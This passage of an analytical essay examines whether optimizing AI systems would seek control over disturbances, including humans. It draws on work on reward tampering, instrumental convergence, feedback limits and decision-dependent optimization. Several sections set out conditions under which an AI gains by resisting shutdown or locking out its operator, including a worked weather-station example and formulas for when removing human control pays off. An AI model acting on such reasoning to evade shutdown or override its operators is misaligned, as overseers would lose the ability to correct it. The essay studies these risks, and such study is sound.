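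The designers could try to correct the agent's belief by putting the paper in front of the camera and rewarding the agent according to the box anyway. But the reward has to reach the agent by some physical route, and the same ambiguity could arise at the next point along it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the problem at the end of that route, where a computer stores the reward in memory. An agent that understood its own hardware could notice that every past success had ended with a high number in one memory location. It could conclude that it only needed to change that number, much as a grizzly bear trained with fish might realize that it can take the fish. The paper argues that even the possibility of future tampering would give an agent a strong reason to preserve itself and to deceive people, because its operators might notice and object.

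The argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead, considers the test's downsides small enough to try it, and aims at reward in the first place. Training an agent with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will aim at them, an objection Cohen discusses on Hear This Idea. The podcast's host also stresses that the argument describes only one of the ways AI could go wrong. An agent that chose each action only to maximize its next reward would have little use for a fortress that took years to build, and Cohen discusses such "myopic" agents as one possible solution.

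The conclusion about energy also assumes that an agent could gain enough power to compete with humans for it and would beat them in a direct contest. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* likewise says the conclusion depends on two assumptions, and quotes Cohen asking whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

### Robustness and the off switch

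Flint's definition of an optimizing system supports a version of the argument that doesn't refer to beliefs or rewards, because it requires only that a system keep reaching its target states despite disturbances. One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it will still arrive at the right answer. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls overnight, a team of builders will put them back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, since moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

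Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball will roll to the bottom of a valley, but a barrier can stop it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone, so by Flint's definition they optimize more strongly.

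A commenter on Flint's essay argues that as AI systems become more general, they will also become robust to more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People might then be unable to correct a system that was pursuing a slightly different task from the one they wanted.

Flint's examples show that robustness can be very uneven. The robot helps the ball past barriers but adds new weaknesses, since cutting a wire or changing one bit of its memory might stop it. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone corrupts critical parts of its software. Both machines cope well with changes to the things they act on but badly with changes to themselves. A robot could therefore become excellent at lifting balls over barriers without becoming any harder to switch off.

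The system's robustness would extend to the off switch only if the system could affect whether someone presses it or whether pressing it works, and if its training or planning favoured doing so. We can't tell from Flint's definition whether either condition holds. The definition describes how a system behaves when something disturbs it, so we can use it to identify a machine that resists shutdown, but not to show that making machines more robust will produce one.

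### Fewer disturbances or more responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the argument some mathematical support. The law assumes that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Under that assumption, an optimizer with two responses to eight possible disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8/2 = 4.

The same reasoning limits the probability of any single outcome. Each of the two responses can lead to a given outcome in at most one of the eight cases, so the optimizer can get the outcome it wants at most 25% of the time. With *n* equally likely disturbances and *m* responses, the best possible chance is *m*/*n*, capped at 100%.

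| Disturbances that can still occur | Best chance with 2 responses | Best chance with 4 responses | Best chance with 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under these conditions, halving the number of disturbances raises the limit by as much as doubling the number of responses. To guarantee one outcome, an optimizer needs either eight responses or fewer disturbances. Adding responses may also take it beyond its intended domain, because they often require extra tools, sensors or authority. For example, a caretaker who couldn't lock the window might ask for a second boiler and a key to every office.

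But Ashby's condition assumes that toleration is impossible. Good insulation violates this condition by keeping the indoor temperature nearly the same on cold and mild nights. In Ashby's game, the regulator could beat the first four disturbances by always playing the same column. An optimizer that can find such a response needs neither eight responses nor fewer disturbances.

The demand for a single outcome is also unusually strict. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, notes that living things rarely have to keep a variable at one precise value. Heart rate and blood sugar can vary within limits, and some of that variation is useful, as when it prepares an animal to fight or flee. If a caretaker accepts any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees, several outcomes count as success. If all four outcomes remaining in the example are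 acceptable, two responses could be enough for all eight disturbances.

Some variation in the surroundings is also worth keeping. Seth quotes Ashby's distinction between variation that an organism must block and variation that it can use to block the rest. A smell that gets stronger near food is useful to an animal only because it varies. An optimizer that made its whole environment constant would lose such signals, and might cope badly with the disturbances it had failed to remove.

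The law also doesn't determine which method an optimizer would choose. Seth discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of an organism that faces a poison. The organism could evolve to protect itself by making the poison harmless inside its body, moving it away, or spraying something on it. Which of these is likely to evolve depends on what the organism can do and what it would have to give up to do it.

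### What feedback cannot suppress

The other formal support concerns feedback, such as a thermostat's, which corrects errors after a delay and can therefore make some disturbances worse. Suppose alternating sun and cloud warm and cool a room in a twenty-minute cycle, and the heating takes ten minutes to have an effect. Heat triggered when the room is coldest arrives when it is warmest. If the temperature rose and fell over a whole day, a ten-minute delay would hardly matter.

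Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a precise version of this limit in the 1940s. Let S(ω) be the sensitivity, which compares the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with and without feedback. If the size of S is 0.1, the feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth, and if it is 2, the feedback doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral, in its usual modern form, is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ).

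Each term on the right corresponds to one way the system would run away if the feedback loop were open, and pₖ measures how fast that runaway grows. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system is stable by itself, the right-hand side is zero and the two areas have to balance, but if it is unstable, the amplification has to outweigh the suppression.

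Suppose feedback cuts disturbances tenfold across one band of frequencies. If all the amplification falls in another band of the same width, the feedback multiplies disturbances there by ten. A designer can reduce that factor to 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, by spreading the amplification evenly over a band four times as wide, but cannot eliminate the amplification.

The result applies to linear systems with a single feedback loop that stay stable and whose behaviour doesn't change over time. At high frequencies, the loop's response must also weaken faster than in inverse proportion to the frequency. If it weakens only in inverse proportion, feedback can suppress disturbances at every frequency. Physical loops usually have enough extra delays to meet this requirement.

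Removing a disturbance avoids this trade-off. If nobody opens the window, the thermostat has no sudden draughts to amplify. Removing disturbances could therefore give an optimizer that relies on feedback a benefit that better feedback cannot.

The optimizer still has options that Bode's integral doesn't limit, such as insulation or an outdoor sensor that detects cold weather before the room cools. The integral also gives every frequency equal weight, whereas most real disturbances are stronger at some frequencies than at others. A designer can suppress the slow changes that matter most in an office and accept amplification at frequencies where disturbances are weak. Total variation can then drop a great deal even though the areas of suppression and amplification balance. Neither Bode nor Ashby shows that an optimizer can remove a disturbance, that removing it would take little effort, or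 that the optimizer would prefer to do so.

### Which premise does the work

The arguments for control depend on three assumptions about the optimizer. First, it treats any increase in the probability of its outcome as a gain, however high that probability already is. Second, it can act on the sources of disturbance, including people. Third, doing so sacrifices little that it values, even after accounting for the risk of failure.

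Open-ended concern explains why an optimizer would keep working after it had almost certainly succeeded, but not what it would do next. An AI that wanted a car to stay red could buy tougher paint, repaint the car every week, or lock up everyone who owned blue paint. Time limits can also weaken this premise. In an example from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, an agent has to deliver milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only slow it down.

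An optimizer can control disturbances only if it has the reach to affect them. Without that reach, it can only do more to tolerate or compensate for them, however much certainty it wants. Bostrom assumes this reach in the form of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter similarly assume that the agent would win a direct contest with humans.

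Even if both premises hold, an optimizer may do better by leaving people in control. In one of Bostrom's own proposals, an AI values secret number sequences, which its operators hand out as rewards and can destroy if it tries to seize them. The first sequence gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever get, and the next gives it 99% of what is left. Cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next sequence, while defecting carries at least a 2% risk. If losing one sequence means losing all the later ones too, cooperating is worth more than 98.01% of the remaining value (0.99 × 0.99), while defecting is worth at most 98%.

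This AI gives as much weight to probability as the paperclip maker does, and it cooperates because defecting is riskier. But the difference in risk is tiny, and Bostrom lists reasons why it might disappear. The operators might change their minds, raise their standards or become unable to provide the rewards. If the AI judged these risks greater than the risk of seizing the rewards, it would seize them for the same reason it had cooperated.

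*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines a similar choice. Its AI cares only about its own reward, and can either accept the risk that people will shut it down or pay a cost to remove their control. The paper finds a strong incentive to remove control if the AI is patient enough or the risk of shutdown is significant. A stripped-down version shows how these factors interact. Suppose the AI earns one unit of reward in each period, multiplies the value of rewards by γ for every period it has to wait, and faces a probability *p* of shutdown between one period and the next. Removing human control at a cost *C* is worthwhile if

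C < 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the AI's future is worth 100 units without human control and about 50 with it, so the AI would give up as much as about 50 units to remove that control. With γ = 0.9 and the same risk, the two values are 10 and about 9.2, so it would give up less than one unit. As γ approaches 1, the amount it would give up grows without limit. The paper claims that such an agent would accept virtually any loss to avoid shutdown, but in this version that is true only of an almost perfectly patient agent.

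The formula also assumes that taking control always works. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, the patient AI needs a slightly better than even chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying has no other downside. An impatient AI would need a chance of about 92%.

Of the three premises, the conclusion seems to depend most on the one that the optimizer gives up little by taking control. Almost anything that pursues an outcome prefers it to be more likely, including a caretaker who would never lock a colleague out of an office. The conclusions drawn from the examples are alarming because the examples remove the usual reasons for restraint. The paperclip maker has nothing else to spend its effort on, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare plans with all else equal. Reach matters partly for the same reason, since an AI that is sure to win a conflict risks little by starting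 one.

Yudkowsky and Soares have grounds for assuming that an AI would lose little by interfering with people, because the AI they describe could outwit or defeat anyone who objected. They accept that it would also lose little by leaving people alone, but add that it would lose something. If the AI places no value on people, it will interfere whenever it would lose even less by doing so. A heating system in an ordinary office would lose more by interfering, since the tenants can complain about a locked window and the owner can replace the system within a week.

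## The case that a preference for certainty gives only weak reason to seek control

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer reliable plans whatever it ultimately wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to test claims of this kind. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows, and asks which choices she would probably make simply because she is rational. He finds that she leans toward choices that leave less to chance, but he doubts this gives her much reason to get rid of people.

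### What random desires favour

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function D that gives every possible world a number. A world here is a complete history of everything that ever happens, and a higher number means that it satisfies her better. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W),

which averages the numbers, weighting each world by its probability if she does A.

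Since nobody knows what Sia wants, Gallow treats the numbers for how well each world satisfies her as random. He assumes that they have the same expected value and are independent of one another. Different acts always lead to different worlds, because a world includes what Sia did. Rationality then biases Sia toward an act if she has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* options. With ten options, an 11% chance is enough, so she can be biased toward an act she will probably not choose.

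Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, but a bias can appear when there are three or more. Suppose she can open a box containing a known prize, flip a coin for one of two prizes, or draw one of four prizes from a hat. The box's value is a single random number, the coin's is an average of two, and the hat's is an average of four. Averages tend to be less extreme than single numbers because good and bad prizes partly cancel out. If every number comes from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ P_A(W)²).

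| Act | Possible worlds | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 | σ | 38% |
| Coin | 2 | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Hat | 4 | 0.5σ | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages for an illustration of his own. The box is most often the best option because a single number is more likely to be very high. A single number is also more likely to be very low, so the box has a 38% chance of being the worst option too. The hat's chance of being best couldn't be much lower than it is here, since Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts.

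He finds no similar bias toward survival or resources, because neither makes history more predictable in general. If Sia is new and disruptive to the world, her survival may leave more up to chance than her death would. Improving her own mind may also leave more up to chance, since she can't tell in advance what a smarter version of herself would choose.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she likes it best, so she has an 80% chance of waiting. This tendency can lead her to risk her life instead of protecting it. In a game Gallow describes, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with a round of roulette.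 If her desires are random and she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Sia's remaining bias is toward keeping her current desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever option she currently prefers, so the value of keeping them is the larger of two random numbers. The value of changing them is a third random number, because getting *a* with altered desires is a different outcome from getting *a* with her current ones. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three.

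This bias matters for operators, and Gallow accepts that Sia might resist a shutdown meant to change what she wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Would random desires favour eliminating people?

After Gallow posted a draft of the paper online in 2023, a reader asked whether a bias toward leaving less up to chance would also be a bias toward eliminating other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow gave four replies.

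He first argued that a bias toward an act means only a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* options, so even if the reader was right, we should think it very unlikely that Sia would take steps to eliminate anyone. But that definition doesn't limit how large the bias can be. Suppose one of ten acts has a certain result, while each of the other nine could lead to any of a hundred equally likely worlds. Under the assumptions behind the table, Sia chooses the certain act about 44% of the time and each of the others about 6% of the time. Her chance of choosing any one act can't exceed 50%, because each act has only an even chance of beating any single rival. Within that limit, the size of the bias depends on how much the acts differ in predictability.

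Gallow also pointed out that the bias concerns the predictability of all of history, and that a plan to eliminate people could be unpredictable even if the world without them would be predictable. The plan might have to change at every stage depending on how people responded, and people under attack may be harder to predict than people left alone.

The office window example illustrates both replies. Suppose that if the caretaker leaves the window alone, there is a 50% chance that colleagues will open it and make the room too cold, and nothing else is uncertain, so there are two possible histories. If the caretaker locks the window, the room will certainly stay at 20 degrees, but the colleagues are equally likely to complain, resign, work from home or put up with it, so there are four. Locking the window makes the temperature certain but history as a whole less predictable. A caretaker with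 random desires and at least one option besides these two would therefore be less likely to lock the window than to leave it alone.

Gallow's last reply was that this bias works against the bias toward having more choices. Other agents tend to force decisions on Sia, so she might face fewer choices in a future without people. This is the most speculative of the replies, because people can also take choices away, such as by switching her off. Gallow said he had no sense of which bias would be larger in real decisions.

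Another reader objected that even odds between any two plans don't settle whether an agent will seek power. That depends on whether the best plan is likely to begin with something like improving technology, and many plans might begin that way. Suppose nine plans begin by improving technology and a tenth doesn't, and all ten have certain results. Sia is as likely to prefer the tenth plan as any particular one of the nine, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins by improving technology.

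Gallow agreed that such plans gain from being more numerous, but said they also lose something by leaving more up to chance. He had no idea which effect would be larger. In the earlier example with ten acts, the first effect is slightly larger, since one of the nine technology plans is still best about 56% of the time if they are the unpredictable ones. But that example has only one plan without technology, and a real agent would have countless plans of both kinds. Gallow's model therefore gives no general reason to expect power-seeking, but it doesn't rule it out.

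### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power, because the extra lotteries can't make its best option worse and might make it better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get it.

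By this measure, survival usually adds to an agent's power, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying. Gallow found no general bias toward survival. The results differ because Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same outcome. In Gallow's model, a history in which Sia dies is a different world from one in which she lives and does nothing, and she might prefer either. Tarsney's model seems to better fit an optimizer that cares only about an office's temperature, since it has no preference between two histories in which the office is equally warm.

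But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict every choice without information about the agent's goals. To illustrate the example in his proof, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The boost raises one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally would choose the veto, because it removes the danger. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest equally would choose the boost, because it would get what it wants 25% of the time, compared with 11% under the veto.

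The appeal of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of getting almost all of it. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better, whatever the agent wanted. Almost absolute power would be almost as attractive, and Tarsney thinks it would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world where even the strongest agents have powerful rivals, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting behaviour. The argument about near-absolute power therefore applies much better to Bostrom's example of an AI with a decisive lead over everyone else than to a heating controller.

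Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. For example, friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over the order if each would give way to anyone who suggested different toppings, but people who want different things and refuse to give way can't all have that power. He also notes that a tendency to seek power can be dangerous without being overwhelming, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

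### What would help and what an agent will do

An agent may not seek power even when having it would help. Gallow, for example, says that a billion dollars might be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

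- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would lose little by interfering with people, since it could defeat anyone who objected. Thorstad's example shows that an agent can lose something it values even when nobody can punish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some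 weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad also criticizes the best-known formal argument for convergence, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They take the rewards an agent might attach to different states of the world, shuffle them among the states, and check which act is best under most shufflings. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of three working states or in a shutdown state. The highest reward lands on a working state in three quarters of the shufflings, so avoiding shutdown is best under most of them.

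Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. With nine dream states and three working states, the highest reward is in Dreamland three times out of four. If the counting argument is sound, designers could avoid the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. But counting states is a poor guide to whether a sophisticated agent would avoid shutdown if it would treat all the dream states as much the same.

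Thorstad thinks the deeper problem is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. He could also harm her in many other ways, but the number of ways hardly makes him more likely to want to. Similarly, he argues, a capable agent with reasonable training is unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of the values its designers intended.

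Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as evidence that language models are less prone to take a badly specified goal literally. Asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o answered that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize the moral objection, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on a goal.

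Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than is needed to argue that optimizers seek control. A heating system that locks the windows and stops its manager from changing the settings is acting outside its intended domain, even though it poses no threat to humanity. To argue for control-seeking on this scale, it would be enough to show that optimizers pursue power in some circumstances.

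Turner has since objected to a different argument, that the danger lies in the space of possible plans and not in the AI's psychology. He says the world determines which plans would work, but the way an AI selects plans determines which one it carries out. Suppose the plan most likely to keep the office warm involves locking the windows and works 99% of the time, while the best plan that respects the colleagues' wishes works 95% of the time. Those success rates depend on the office. A system that always takes the plan with the highest chance of success will lock the windows, while one that searches only among acceptable plans will accept the lower chance.

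One critic answered that the space of plans might still be the best rough explanation. If nearly all plans that achieve something extremely ambitious are dangerous, an AI might well choose a dangerous one unless something steered it away. Turner allows that optimizing hard for success might produce systems that select dangerous plans by default, but he regards this as a conjecture about how those systems choose. A demand for robust outcomes bears on that conjecture because it rewards a higher chance of success and, unless the designers add something else to the score, doesn't reward leaving the window alone.

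### An agent with an assigned goal

Gallow's and Tarsney's results concern agents whose goals are unknown, but designers usually train an optimizer to do something in particular. One reader of Gallow's draft objected that real agents would value similar worlds similarly, and that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces. Gallow had deliberately set this issue aside, though he accepts that it is fair to think training Sia, his hypothetical agent, for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. He used random desires because Bostrom's argument starts from the idea that we can't infer anything about what an agent wants from its intelligence alone.

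The assumption makes a large difference in the office example. Suppose an optimizer cares only whether the room stays at 20 degrees. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it ranks plans by their chance of success, so it prefers locking the window, which scores 1, to leaving it alone, which scores 0.5. The colleagues may complain, resign or work from home, but the room stays at 20 degrees in every case. An agent with random desires was more likely to prefer leaving the window alone, because that choice left two possible histories instead of four.

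Gallow's replies about the size of the bias and the predictability of history therefore don't show that people are safe from this optimizer. His point about unpredictable responses still applies, but only to responses that could affect the temperature, such as a colleague persuading the landlord to replace the heating system. A colleague working from home wouldn't matter. Similarly, other agents are valuable to the optimizer only if they help with the temperature, so it has reason to keep a colleague who can repair the boiler, whether or not that colleague gives it more choices.

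A known goal removes Tarsney's problem of incomplete rankings, because every option can be ranked by its chance of achieving that goal. But it also narrows the kinds of power the optimizer has reason to seek. The heating system has an immediate use for the window lock but not for the payroll. It would have reason to control the payroll only if money could make the room more reliably warm, for example by paying for a second boiler. A demand for certainty about one outcome therefore gives the optimizer a reason to control whatever affects that outcome, and how far that control extends depends on how many things affect it.

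The objections from Thorstad and Turner are stronger because they don't depend on random goals. An agent told to secure an outcome can still value other things. A language model that has learned from human writing might respect the colleagues' wishes even if its instructions mention only the temperature, but a planner that scores actions solely by their chance of keeping the room warm has no such reason to respect them. Whether Thorstad's objection applies therefore depends on what else the system values or what its designers have forbidden, and the demand for certainty determines neither.

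*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to Gallow without assuming anything about the distribution of goals. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to the agent. If those premises hold, doubts about random desires don't affect this conclusion. But the argument doesn't show how large the disadvantage is. An operator who might override a heating system once in ten years is a disadvantage to it in this sense, but locking the operator out would also create trouble for the system.

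## When removing a disturbance beats tolerating it

A caretaker who wants a reliably warm office faces one of two mathematical problems, depending on whether the caretaker's actions can change the disturbances. If the disturbances are fixed, the problem is to choose an action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(d) · P(success | a, d).

The sum runs over every possible disturbance *d*, including the case in which nothing goes wrong. P(d) is the probability of *d*, and P(success | a, d) is the chance of success when the caretaker does *a* and *d* occurs. If the caretaker can influence the disturbances, the problem is to maximize

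Σ P(d | a) · P(success | a, d),

in which the probability of each disturbance depends on the action.

The window lock changes only P(d | a), so it does not affect the first sum, while insulation raises that sum. Either can raise the second sum, so acting on the source of a disturbance can improve the result only in the second problem.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, make a similar distinction for predictive models, which can change the behaviour they predict. A video site, for example, can get better results by learning what its viewers like, or by steering them toward videos that suit the site. Applied to the second problem, with S(a, d) short for P(success | a, d) and a₀ for what the optimizer does now, the split is

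Σ P(d | a) S(a, d) = Σ P(d | a₀) S(a, d) + Σ [P(d | a) − P(d | a₀)] S(a, d).

The first sum on the right measures how well *a* performs under the disturbances as they are. Toleration and compensation raise this sum. The second sum measures what the optimizer gains by changing how often the disturbances occur.

Whether a planner can reduce a disturbance or must tolerate it can change the whole plan. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, give the example of a planner choosing a route through a network where one link might turn out 50% longer than expected, or that 50% might be split among several links. The planner wants the route with the shortest worst-case length. The route that is normally shortest has a length of 95, but this rises to 127 if its longest link grows by the full 50%. A planner that cannot affect the links takes a detour made of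 five shorter links, with a normal length of 97.4 and a worst case of 110.15. A planner that can secure one link, so that it grows by at most 10%, uses the long link and secures it, which gives a worst case of 108.1.

Securing the link is only about two units better than taking the detour, and this example includes no penalty for securing it. If the penalty were equivalent to three extra units of length, the detour would be better. The value of removing a disturbance therefore depends on how good the best alternative is, and here the detour tolerates the disturbance well. *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) describes the general trade-off between the cost of robustness and the investment needed to influence the uncertainty.

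Influencing a disturbance is also different from learning about it sooner. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes decisions that determine when a planner learns something from decisions that change the probabilities. A medical test reveals a disease without making it less common, whereas strengthening a road makes it less likely to fail. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024) covers problems like the road, where the resources a planner gives each component affect its later capacity. The literature on decisions that change probabilities is still sparse, according to *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026). Standard robust optimization fixes the possible disturbances in advance, so its results don't automatically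 hold for an optimizer that can change those disturbances.

### How far the optimizer can reach

Someone could ask for a "robust" result in exactly the same words in both problems. Which one the optimizer faces depends on its reach.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for this, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It proves that an agent can have an incentive to control something as a means to its goal only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the goal. A caretaker would benefit from controlling the weather but has no reason to try, because the caretaker's decisions don't affect it. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the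 user's opinions.

A causal chain can have many steps, so an optimizer with no access to a lock may still affect it by emailing somebody who has a key. The test shows where an incentive is possible, but Everitt and colleagues note that it can't be used to compare how strong different incentives are.

An optimizer also has to find the actions within its reach. Nohadani and Sharma prove that a general version of their problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, although the corresponding problem with fixed disturbances is tractable. They give workable methods for cases in which each way of influencing a disturbance is a yes-or-no choice. A weak search might still miss an opportunity for removal that a stronger one would find.

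Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of a firm's reach called performative power, which is the largest average change the firm could cause in the people it deals with, using the actions available to it. Under suitable conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to this power. A firm with none can only do its best under current conditions, like a seller too small to affect the market price. *Performative Power* (2022), which introduced the measure, found in a simple model that a monopoly can have a great deal of it, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. This result shows that reach depends on an optimizer's surroundings as well as its abilities. For example, the same heating software has less influence over tenants who can easily switch to another supplier.

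Designers can misjudge what an optimizer is able to control if they treat a disturbance as fixed when it is only difficult or expensive to change. Abaqus' *Taguchi Robust Design*, a guide to the engineering method of that name, defines noise factors as uncertain parameters that a designer can't control, or that are difficult or expensive to control. If an optimizer can easily control one of the difficult or expensive ones, the designer's list of noise factors doesn't match the problem the optimizer faces.

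### A device that has to run for a year

An invented example shows how large the incentive to remove a disturbance can be. A planning program chooses the hardware and settings for a weather station to maximize the chance that it runs for a year. Heat has a 10% chance of ending the task, power cuts have a 2% chance, and there is a 1% chance that the operator will reconfigure the station for another job. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 87.3%.

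The planner can redesign the station to run cooler, add a battery, and lock the operator out. For now, suppose the lock-out always works and carries no risk.

| Version of the station | Heat | Power cuts | Operator | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 2% | 1% | 87.3% |
| With redesign | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 96.5% |
| With redesign and battery | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1% | 98.3% |
| With redesign, battery and lock-out | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.3% |

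The redesign adds about nine percentage points, whereas locking the operator out of the original station would add less than one. A planner with a limited budget would therefore start with the heat. But once the planner has dealt with heat and power, the operator accounts for most of the remaining risk. If the operator has a 1% chance of ending the task, even a station that never overheats or loses power has at most a 99% chance of success. Someone who demands 99.5% is therefore asking the planner to make the operator less likely to end the task, perhaps without realizing it.

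A real lock-out might go wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the operator ends the task, *r* the chance that the lock-out attempt ruins it, and *R* the chance that the station survives everything else. The attempt raises the chance of success if

R(1 − r) > R(1 − q), or more simply r < q.

The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it has less than a 1% chance of ruining the task, even ignoring its other drawbacks. If there is a 5% chance that the operator notices a changed password and dismantles the station, locking the operator out would lower the improved station's chance of success from 98.3% to 94.3%. If the lock-out only halves the risk from the operator, its own chance of ruining the task has to be below about 0.5%.

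Since *R* cancels, this limit is the same for a well-built station and a badly built one. Improving the station therefore doesn't make a risky lock-out worthwhile, but it does leave fewer alternatives to one. The rule also favours mild ways of removing a disturbance, such as asking the operator to leave the station alone, because the optimizer would lose almost nothing if the operator refused.

Tolerating a disturbance can weaken the incentive to remove it. If a second sensor let the station do both jobs, a reconfiguration might end the original task only one time in ten. The risk the operator poses to that task would fall to 0.1%, and locking the operator out would have to be ten times safer to be worthwhile. Making it easy for an optimizer to accommodate its operator's requests may therefore be a practical safeguard, but it doesn't help when the operator wants the original task to stop.

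### When the operator also makes repairs

So far the operator has only been a risk to the task. Now suppose that the operator also repairs half of the failures caused by heat and power, but still has a 1% chance of ending the task by reconfiguring the station. The lock-out is again free of risk.

| Version of the station | Chance of a heat or power failure | Success with the operator | Success without the operator |
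|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8% | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| With redesign | 2.5% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| With redesign and battery | 0.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

The planner should keep the operator at the original station, even after the redesign. Adding the battery to the redesigned station makes locking the operator out the better choice.

The choice depends on whether the operator is more likely to save the task or to end it. For the original station, the operator has a 5.9% chance of repairing a failure that would have ended the task, and about a 0.9% chance of ending a task that would otherwise have succeeded. For the fully improved station, the chance of a useful repair falls to about 0.35%, while the chance of ending the task is still about 1%. More generally, if *F* is the chance of another failure and the operator repairs a fraction *ρ* of such failures, keeping the operator is better when

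ρF > q[1 − (1 − ρ)F].

With the numbers above, locking out the operator becomes the better choice when *F* falls to about 2%. Improving the station's design robustness therefore gives the planner more reason to control its operator, because a station that rarely breaks has less need of someone to repair it. The remaining repairs reduce the highest acceptable risk for a lock-out of the fully improved station from 1% to about 0.65%.

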